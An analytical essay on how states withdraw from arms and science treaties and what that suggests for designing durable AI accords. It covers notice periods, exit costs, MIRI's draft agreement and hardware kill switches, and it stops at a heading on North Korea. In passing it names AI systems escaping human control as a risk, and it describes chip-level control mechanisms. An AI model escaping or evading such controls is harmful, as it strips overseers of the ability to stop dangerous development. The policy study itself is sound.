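# Withdrawals from science and arms agreements and what they show about lasting AI accords

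## How states leave agreements, and where AI accords stand

States have left many of the hundreds of agreements on weapons and scientific research that governments signed in the twentieth century. The United States left the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, in 2002, and the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, in 2019. Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, in 2020. Spain left CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The United States left ITER, a fusion reactor project that seven partners are now building in southern France, during its design phase and rejoined in 2003.

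These cases now matter to people who want international accords on artificial intelligence (AI). An accord is any agreement between states, whether or not it is legally binding; a treaty is an accord that is. In September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators asked President Donald Trump to seek a verifiable AI safety agreement with China and compared the task with Soviet-American arms negotiations, the news agency IANS reported in *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). People disagree about which features made the older agreements last. Some think states join and stay because they can leave easily and lawfully. Others want members to lose something by leaving, such as their share in an expensive machine. Others credit verification, the checking of compliance. Sceptics hold that governments stay only while an agreement serves their interests, whatever its text provides.

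### Ways out of a treaty

The most familiar way to leave a treaty is withdrawal, also called denunciation, in which a state decides on its own to end its membership. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* that a withdrawal ends a treaty between two parties, but a treaty with more parties normally continues among the rest. Most treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out whether, when and how a party may leave and usually requires a notice period between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect.

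A state that suspends a treaty stops performing it without leaving it, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A suspended treaty remains in force, so the parties can resume it without negotiating or ratifying it again. New START expired in February 2026 because its text allowed no further extension. When an agreement does allow renewal, a state or organisation can end it by declining to renew, as CERN's member states did in 2024 with the laboratory's cooperation agreement with Russia.

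The remaining routes out of an agreement depend on what other parties do. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may terminate or suspend the treaty. Some organisations can also expel a member. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Under CERN's founding convention, the CERN Council can vote by a two-thirds majority of all members to remove a member that fails to meet its obligations. The arms treaties have no provision for expulsion, because expelling a violator would free it from the limits it had broken.

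### The default rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets general rules for leaving treaties, which mostly apply where a treaty has no exit terms of its own. Helfer calls states the "undisputed masters" of exit rules because they can write almost any terms they like. The convention covers treaties between states. A parallel convention of 1986, not yet in force, extends nearly identical rules to treaties involving international organisations, which matters for ITER because Euratom is a party to the ITER agreement. The United States never ratified the 1969 convention, though its governments have accepted much of it as customary law.

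Under Article 54, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer explains that a state that announces its departure without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, and may be in breach if it stops performing.

Article 56 covers treaties with no exit provision. A state may leave one only if the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepared the convention, had disagreed about such treaties, and this wording left the disagreement unresolved. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the Commission in 1957, presumed that they lasted until all their parties agreed to end them, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock, reporting in 1963,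 rejected that presumption and sorted treaties into lists by type. Under his scheme, states could leave treaties on technical and scientific cooperation and those that founded international organisations, among others, but disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The Commission could not agree on the lists, and the final article refers only to the treaty's nature and the parties' intentions, both of which Helfer describes as frequently unclear.

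State practice has also been messy when an agreement has no exit clause, as two cases show. The Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states quit the World Health Organization but soon came back, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues they had missed. In 1997, North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee answered that no state could denounce it, and the Secretary-General also rejected the attempt, but on the ground that every other party would have to consent.

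Article 60 applies only to a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured state may then terminate or suspend it in whole or in part. If it has more, the others can terminate it or expel the violator only if they all agree. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend the treaty if it is one where a breach by one party radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example.

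Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Hungary used this argument, among others, to try to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams across the Danube, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997. A government that wants to leave because circumstances have changed has a much better chance if the treaty has a withdrawal clause.

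Article 70 governs the consequences of withdrawal. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a departing state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but it keeps the rights and obligations, including debts, that performance had already created.

### The supreme-interests clause

Most arms treaties since 1963 have used a withdrawal formula introduced by the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article IV lets a party withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events connected with what the treaty covers have put its "supreme interests" at risk. American negotiators wanted an express right to leave because states outside the treaty, above all China, might go on testing. The Soviet Union held that sovereign states could leave treaties anyway, and the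 clause accommodates this view by describing withdrawal as an exercise of "national sovereignty". China tested its first bomb in October 1964, but no party withdrew.

The words "it decides" let the withdrawing state judge for itself whether the events are extraordinary and its interests in danger, and the clause gives no court or other party the power to overrule it. The later treaties kept this rule and added procedural requirements. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 requires a withdrawing state to explain which events it is relying on, and to notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties. This gives the Council some time to react before the withdrawal takes effect.

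| Treaty | Year of signature | Notice period | Who must receive notice | Statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Three months | All other parties | No |
| NPT | 1968 | Three months | All other parties, Security Council | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Three months | All other parties, Security Council | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
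| INF Treaty | 1987 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 90 days | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary, Security Council | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | 1996 | Six months | As for chemical weapons | Yes |
| New START | 2010 | Three months | The other party | Yes |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, though secondary tables sometimes list six. Notice periods have not lengthened over time, and New START required half as much notice as the ABM Treaty, which preceded it by almost four decades. A notice period can also be interrupted. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in March 1993, halted its withdrawal one day before the three months were up, and declared in January 2003 that only the one remaining day was needed. The other parties have never settled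 whether that withdrawal was valid.

### Three kinds of agreement and five cases

What a state gives up by leaving depends on what the agreement does. The ABM and INF treaties were agreements of mutual restraint, in which each side gave up certain weapons in return for the other doing the same. A government that left regained its freedom to build those weapons but gave its rival the same freedom. ITER and CERN are shared facilities. Their members pay for a machine that few of them would build alone, and a member that leaves loses its place while the others go on using it. Euratom is a supranational regulator with legal authority inside its member states. Among other things, it runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection that show nuclear material is not going into weapons. A state that leaves has to find another way to do that work.

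| Accord | Year of signature | Exit terms | Who left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Supreme-interests clause, six months' notice | United States, 2002 | Treaty ended |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Supreme-interests clause, six months' notice | United States, 2019, after both sides had suspended | Treaty ended |
| Euratom | 1957 | No clause of its own at first; now the European Union's Article 50, with two years to negotiate, extendable | Britain, 2020 | Euratom continues; Britain runs its own safeguards |
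| ITER | 2006 | No withdrawal in the first ten years, and none at all for the host; a leaver still owes its share of construction | Nobody under the 2006 agreement; the United States left the earlier design phase and returned in 2003 | Construction continues |
| CERN | 1953 | Withdrawal on written notice, effective at the end of the following financial year | Yugoslavia, 1961; Spain, 1969, returning in 1983 | Laboratory continues; cooperation with Russia, never a member, lapsed in 2024 |

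### AI accords in December 2026

States have much less to withdraw from in AI. The first binding AI treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, mainly through domestic law, and to report periodically to a conference of the parties. It has no international inspectors. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. These exclusions leave out much of what proponents of AI arms control worry about.

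Leaving this convention would be easy. Under Article 35, any party may denounce it at any time by notifying the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and need not give a reason or cite extraordinary events. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

The clause does not yet apply to anyone. The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, still listed no other ratifications. It listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. The European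 Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. China, which took no part in the drafting, has not signed. It could join only after the convention is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

The United States and China have no AI treaty, only a series of talks. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to staffing by generalist diplomats, who had neither the technical capacity to assess advanced models nor the authority to act on them. That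 may be right, but a single case cannot show whether better-staffed talks would have continued under a new president.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington at first issued no matching statement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussion in that round of trade talks as the first session of the dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

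The proposal became an agreement within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts, which match closely. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promises another exchange "by November 2026", where the Chinese text has "in November 2026". Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and says they are not arms control.

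On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he does not mention a November session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. It is unclear whether either existed in early December. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the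 G20 summit in Miami.

The announced terms of the dialogue and the channel include no withdrawal clause or notice period. Either government could stop attending the dialogue or answering the channel without having to explain why.

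## The case for an easy, lawful way out

A binding accord on AI would need terms for leaving, and some argue that governments should make those terms easy. Helfer (2005) made the case at length in *Exiting Treaties*, at a time when international lawyers had mostly ignored or deplored withdrawal. He quotes the lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who in 1969 called it "a mask for anarchy". The worst example for such critics was the League of Nations, because Germany, Italy and Japan all used their right to withdraw in the decade before the Second World War. Helfer accepts that leaving can damage cooperation, but argues that the right to leave also helps bring it about.

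### Exit as insurance

A government signing a treaty cannot know how the world, or its own politics, will change. Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy, because it lets a state leave with little penalty if the treaty's benefits prove smaller than expected. He expects that with such a clause, more states will ratify a treaty and accept deeper obligations than they would if they could never leave.

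An illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. A government expects to gain 10 from an accord if conditions hold, and sees a 30% chance that they turn bad. If they turn bad and it cannot leave, it loses 40. If it can leave, it loses only 5. Without a withdrawal clause, joining is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

so the government stays out. With a clause, joining is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = +5.5

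so it signs. On these figures, a government that could never leave would join only if it put the risk below 20%. With a clause it would join at any risk below about 67%.

In the first sum, a state without a clause has no way out. In practice it can break the treaty, and if it would lose less than about 23 by doing so, instead of 40, joining is worthwhile even without a clause. The clause is therefore worth most as insurance where a state would lose a lot by breaking the treaty. Leaving lawfully does reduce some of the losses. Helfer points out that a state that follows the withdrawal procedure has not breached the treaty, so the others cannot respond with violations of their own or take it before the treaty's tribunal for ceasing to comply. They can still deny it the treaty's benefits, if those can be withheld from outsiders.

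Forbidding exit does not reliably keep states in an agreement. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1950s, though its constitution had no withdrawal clause. All three later returned, and the United States won an amendment that allowed members to withdraw.

### Exit as a signal and as bargaining power

A government that wants to stop complying with a treaty could often cheat in secret, but Helfer argues that it may leave openly partly to protect its reputation. He expects a state that gives notice, follows the rules and explains itself to lose less standing than one caught cheating, because it shows some respect for law. However, he thinks politically prominent exits, such as leaving an international organisation, may do more lasting harm to a state's reputation than breaking a single rule. Leaving a major AI accord would probably be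 such an exit.

Exit terms can also reveal, before anyone joins, which states are serious about complying. Helfer argues that a strict clause, or a ban on leaving, deters those that are not. Once the treaty is in force, a lenient clause releases members that would otherwise become habitual violators. Negotiators have to choose between these advantages when they write the clause.

Helfer bases his point about bargaining power on the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed in 1970 how the threat to leave an organisation can strengthen a member's voice inside it. The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, taking its funding with it, and rejoined each after they made changes it had wanted. It also gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited airlines' liability for accidents, but cancelled the notice after winning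 new liability rules. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the new body's whole package of obligations or lose the old agreement's benefits.

These examples favour powerful states, which can extract concessions by threatening to leave because they pay a large share of the budget or because the others need their market. Most members cannot do this. A state that carries out the threat also loses some of its leverage, because it no longer sends delegates or helps write the rules.

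### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left such a treaty every ten days on average. Withdrawals and ratifications both grew over the decades, and the rate of withdrawal stayed roughly level or fell slightly.

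The withdrawals were concentrated in few treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member this way. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, including 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war. Helfer suggests that states use withdrawal to clear away outdated agreements, though older treaties have also had more time to lose members.

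Many of these exits were routine. Under some ILO conventions, for instance, a state that ratifies a revised version automatically leaves the old one. But the database omits threats to leave, withdrawal notices that states cancelled before they took effect, and all bilateral treaties, including most nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The figures refute the older belief that withdrawal is extremely rare. They offer little evidence for or against Helfer's main claim, because nobody can count the states that joined only because they could leave.

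### How clauses and notice periods vary

Withdrawal clauses vary a great deal, which suggests that lawyers do not merely copy them from one treaty to the next. Huikuri (2023) gives examples from both ends of the range. A member of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no withdrawal in its first three years, and the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves.

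In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) drew a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection, and recorded whether each had a withdrawal clause and on what terms. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that 60% had one. Almost all the human rights treaties did, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The clauses most often required twelve or six months' notice, and some also barred withdrawal for the first few years. Most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, and Helfer thinks withdrawal clauses are more common in multilateral ones.

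Koremenos and Nau then compared notice periods with the kind of problem each treaty addressed, across 86 agreements, apparently those in the sample with withdrawal clauses. Notice periods tended to be longer where the treaty faced an enforcement problem, in which each state could gain by defecting while the others cooperated. Koremenos later found a related pattern, which Helfer (2019) summarises in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Treaties meant to bind governments that might later be tempted to reverse themselves tended to have longer waiting periods before any party may leave at all.

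This pattern suggests that negotiators make withdrawal slower where the temptation to defect is strong, which complicates the case for easy exit. Arms treaties fit the pattern poorly, because most have a supreme-interests clause that requires only three to six months' notice.

Some evidence suggests that states also prefer slower exits. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few such agreements existed. A long notice period protects members against others leaving suddenly, which matters in environmental agreements because a state that leaves still benefits from the cleaner air.

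States were also more likely to sign when they had often accepted the same type of clause before. Peacock and colleagues attribute this to advisers who work on one treaty after another and come to favour familiar wording. If they are right, habit explains part of the variation, and the presence of a clause is weaker evidence that anyone weighed its advantages and drawbacks.

### What an easy exit costs the other members

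A withdrawal clause that protects one government also protects its partners, and a partner's promise is worth less when the partner can end it. Helfer concedes that states may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that members will invest less in complying if they fear others will do this.

The same illustration can include this cost. Suppose that even when conditions hold, there is a one-in-four chance that the partner leaves for reasons of its own, and that the abandoned government then loses 20 because its rival has gained ground. Joining with a clause is now worth

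0.7 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20) − 0.3 × 5 = +0.25

which is barely better than staying out. If the partner is as likely to leave as to stay, the figure falls to −5, the same as joining with no way out. An easy exit helps a government that worries mainly about changes in its own circumstances, and does much less for one that worries mainly about its rival.

Richardson and Stähler (2019) reach a related result with a general economic model in *International agreements, economic sovereignty and exit*. In the model, uncertainty about future domestic policy makes cooperation attractive but also creates the risk that a country will renege, and the depth of the agreement affects the likelihood of exit. They find that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, so full cooperation is never best. Cooperation so shallow that no country could want to leave is never best either.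 This is in tension with Helfer's expectation that a withdrawal clause allows deeper commitments. Both can hold if states are always able to renege, because a lawful exit may then be better than an unlawful one even though the risk of losing partners still makes every state promise less.

### A proposal for an AI accord

Finke (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes an accord in which China and the members of NATO limit the number of calculations used to train an AI model (a compute threshold), as a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would. Some states stay outside the accord and have some ability to build advanced AI, but much less than the parties. He also assumes that the parties cannot stop one another by technical means, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

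Most of the older treaties Finke surveys set out how a state can leave, but none sets out what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. He wants an AI accord to have relaxation conditions, tests that, once met, would let the parties raise the compute threshold in steps. Nobody yet knows how to write good ones, so he proposes a five-year accord during which a new organisation would draft them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and all the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the accord by two years or let it end.

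Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties mainly to research and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did. The limits on training would apply from the start, and the parties would put off only the decision on when to loosen them.

Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which an outside state that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the threshold and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is twelve months, but the fastest build of a frontier facility so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit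 by the time the outsider could start training. With a longer notice period, the outsider could be training while the member was still bound by the limit. Four months is short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared.

The calculation leaves little margin, since it works only if members notice the construction at once and, Finke says, if building times stay as they are. The end of the term is a second weakness. Both the relaxation conditions and the extension need agreement, so a government that wanted the accord to end could refuse both and wait, without citing any extraordinary event. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories might suffice if unanimity looks unlikely. That would remove the veto for states outside the group, but the United States and China would surely insist on being in it.

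If one signatory gave notice to withdraw, the others could do the same the next day and be free of the limit almost as soon as it was. This protects them from being left behind, as long as the first state respects the limit during its notice period. But it also means the whole accord could be gone four months after one major power gives notice.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because the clause mainly protects members against that event. In support, he cites disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers and allowed no exit for about fourteen years. The naval treaty is a mixed precedent, because Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed.

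If an accord had no withdrawal clause, its members would have to rely on the general rules on treaties. Finke thinks the rise of an outside competitor might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under those rules. But such a change must be unforeseen, and negotiators would struggle to show that if they had left out the clause because they considered outside competitors and judged them harmless.

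### Why comparing lifespans proves little

The case for easy exit is hard to test by comparing how long treaties with and without withdrawal clauses last, because the two groups differ in other ways. Human rights treaties nearly always have these clauses and security agreements often lack them, so a difference in lifespan might come from the subject. The same goes for notice periods. If treaties with long notice periods broke up more often, the cause might be the enforcement problems that led negotiators to lengthen the notice.

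Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state that expects to grow stronger will bargain for easier exit or a larger share of the gains. An easy exit clause may therefore mean that the parties expected the balance of power to shift, and such a shift could end the treaty whatever its terms.

Even a complete record of signed treaties would leave out the agreements that never came about. In the illustration, a government that sees a 10% risk joins with or without a withdrawal clause, while one that sees a 30% risk joins only with a clause. Accords without clauses would then contain only the safer members and would tend to last longer, even though the clause had brought in more members, as Helfer says it does. His database can't be used to make the comparison because he left out treaties with no express withdrawal clause.

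The environmental study avoids part of this problem. A single state has little control over the final clause in a large negotiation, so it decides whether to sign terms that others largely set. But the agreements still differ in what they require of members, and Peacock and colleagues measured whether states signed, not whether they stayed.

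## The case for making withdrawal costly

Because an easy exit leaves members exposed to one another's departure, some people conclude that negotiators should ensure that members lose a lot by withdrawing. On this view, an accord lasts as long as its members would lose more by leaving than by staying.

### What counts as a cost of leaving

Money that a government has already spent should not affect a rational decision about whether to withdraw. If a government has paid €12 billion towards a shared laboratory, for example, that money is a sunk cost because the government cannot recover it whether it stays or leaves. Ministers may still resist leaving because it would make the spending look wasteful, but that embarrassment would be a consequence of leaving, so it belongs with the penalties below.

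What can hold the government is what it would lose from now on. It would give up the future benefits of membership, such as use of the laboratory. It might lose a forfeitable asset, such as a deposit that the other members could keep. It might also face penalties, from trade sanctions to a damaged reputation. A rational government therefore leaves if

gain from leaving > future benefits lost + assets forfeited + penalties

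Suppose leaving would let the government run its own project worth €5 billion and save €3 billion in future contributions, a gain of €8 billion. It would lose €7 billion in future benefits, a €2 billion deposit and €1 billion in trade with annoyed partners, a total of €10 billion, so it stays. If the laboratory then falls behind schedule and the future benefits drop to €4 billion, the total loss falls to €7 billion and the government leaves.

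Some obligations survive exit, such as a departing ITER member's share of the construction costs. This debt is not an extra penalty, because the government owes the money whether it stays or leaves, but it means that leaving does not save that money. If the government still owed the €3 billion in contributions after leaving, it would gain only 5 by leaving and would stay even in the delayed laboratory.

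None of these sums include the original €12 billion. Past spending binds a project's members only if it produced something that they still want and would lose by leaving, although people sometimes argue that heavy investment alone makes a project safe. Uncertain penalties also count for less than their full size. Sanctions that would cost 10 but have a one-in-five chance of being imposed add only 2 to the expected cost of leaving.

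### Hostages in contracts

In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) studied how firms use forfeitable assets, which he called hostages, to make their promises believable. Such promises and threats both tend to involve specialized investments that are hard to reverse, but one side makes a threat to get ahead of a rival, while parties make credible commitments to protect a relationship they both want.

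In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) uses a simple model in which a supplier can buy special machinery that makes a product cheaply but has no other use. The buyer does not yet know what its customers will pay, and may cancel the order. Suppose the customers' price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the machinery costs 15, and each unit then costs 20 to make. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier must charge 50 to break even, because the buyer cancels half of all orders at that price.

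Now suppose the buyer hands over a hostage worth 15, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier can then break even at a price of 35. Buying costs the buyer only 20 more than cancelling, so it cancels one order in five. Its expected profit rises from 12.5 to 17, after subtracting the hostages it loses. If another firm with ordinary machines offered the product at 45, a buyer that could not post a hostage would buy from that firm, and nobody would invest in the special machinery.

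An exit cost can therefore benefit the party that accepts it, because its partners no longer need to protect themselves against its leaving. This answers the view that states will make deep commitments only if they can leave easily.

Hostages also create dangers, because a holder that values the hostage may provoke a cancellation or exploit a technicality to keep it. Williamson remarks that a king who loves two daughters equally, and must hand one over as a sign of good faith, should send the ugly one. Losing her would hurt him just as much, and the captor would be less tempted to keep her. But a hostage with no value to its holder provides no compensation if the deal fails. The holder must also be willing to seize the hostage. If doing so would harm the holder or start a war, a party that wants to leave may bet that it won't happen.

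In his Nobel lecture, Williamson listed hostages among several safeguards, along with auditing and private ways of settling disputes. He also mentioned a Mesopotamian treaty from about 1750 BC in which the swearer put a curse on himself. If he failed to send troops, his seed would never rise and another man would marry his wife. Williamson presumed that parties turn to such devices when they can do no better.

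### Article XV of MIRI's draft

Finke started from the draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as one example of a possible agreement.

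The United States and China would lead the accord and be the initial members of its Executive Council. The accord would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. An unmonitored group could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article XV begins with conventional terms. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a party may withdraw under a supreme-interests clause by giving 12 months' notice. During those months, however, the withdrawing party must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Under their supervision, it must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to recipients the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

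Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal terms. They chose 12 months to allow time for this work. Finke's four months are meant to free a member quickly if an outsider starts to catch up, whereas under the MIRI draft the parties would stop the outsider.

A state that left could still face what Article XII calls "protective actions". A party could take these if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or was about to. The actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other peaceful measures would come first. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The council would review it afterwards, and the other parties would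 promise not to retaliate.

As an exit rule, Article XV works mostly by reducing what a state gains by leaving. A state that complied with it would have no large clusters left to build with, and would risk attack if it tried to replace them. By leaving, it would also give up what members may do with AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an almost identical Article XV and states that non-parties may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If this worked, a government could still legally withdraw but would have almost no reason to.

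This plan is weak because it relies on the leaver to dismantle its own clusters. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has a strong reason to refuse. If it kept its chips, it could begin a forbidden training run at once, and the 12 months would protect nobody. The other parties could respond only with sanctions and force, which might be enough against a small state. But if the United States or China refused, the other would have to threaten military action against a nuclear power, and the leaver might well doubt the threat.

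### Chips that others can switch off

Scher and colleagues also list three stronger barriers that they did not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's. Manufacturers could build locks into all new AI chips so that the chips ran only with regular approval from several parties, who could withhold it from a state that left. Or states could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

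These are closer to Williamson's hostages than anything in Article XV, because the other parties could seize or disable the chips without the leaver's help. They also carry the danger he described. A kill switch gives its holder no chips, which ought to reduce the temptation to use it, but destroying a rival's computing power is valuable in itself. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either government might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI, and a saboteur might also learn to use it.

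Licences look less dangerous, since a party that withholds approval could later grant it again, but they would not affect existing chips until those wore out. Data centres abroad would need a host that both sides trusted and that was strong enough to resist whichever one wanted its machines back. The host might also want the chips for itself.

Researchers at MIRI say that many such methods are available or could be with "a little technological investment". They recommend that governments start research now on tamper-resistant mechanisms that could verify a chip's location, report what kind of work it is doing and allow remote licensing. Miles Brundage, who formerly headed policy research at OpenAI, discusses similar features in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, including location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers. He wrote that, to his knowledge, none was a major priority for governments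 or industry. An accord that relied on hardware locks would probably need several years of preparation, because the locks have to be built into the chips first.

### A "CERN for AI"

Some proposals offer members a benefit they would want to keep instead of threatening them with penalties. The usual model is CERN. Under a "CERN for AI", states would jointly build and run advanced AI, and a member that left would lose access to it.

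The most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its members would at first be countries in the European Union and European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would take part only in less sensitive work. A member that broke the rules could lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership.

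Brundage proposes a larger coalition, open to companies as well as countries. It would first secure its chips and data centres and work on safety, and only then pool resources to build AI well beyond human abilities and spread the benefits worldwide. He suggests countries would join to gain access to advanced AI, reduce their exposure to attack, improve relations with other members and influence how the project is run.

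Both proposals are mainly about why states would join. The same benefits would keep members in only if states that left could not get them elsewhere. Both plans would share a good deal with outsiders, which reduces what a state would lose by leaving. The Centre for Future Generations wants the institution to publish its models openly at first and restrict access as they become more dangerous. Brundage wants to distribute at least weaker versions around the world.

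A country that withdrew would also take home what its scientists had learned. Brundage suggests dividing algorithmic secrets among different parts of the project so that no leaker or defector could take them all, though he worries that too much internal secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to trust the project.

Shared hardware also gives members less reason to stay as it ages. AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which therefore wants long funding commitments like the seven-year minimum that CERN's members made. A state that left in the fifth year would lose little by giving up the original data centres. The prospect of using the next ones might persuade it to stay, but the members would still have to pay for them.

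Keeping a member in does not guarantee that it will cooperate. Brundage warns that a participant with a secret AI project of its own might use its vote to slow the joint one. Helfer's argument for lenient exit terms applies here, since such terms release members that would otherwise stay and cause trouble. Brundage also asks how the members could wind the project down gracefully if it failed, but does not answer the question.

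### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

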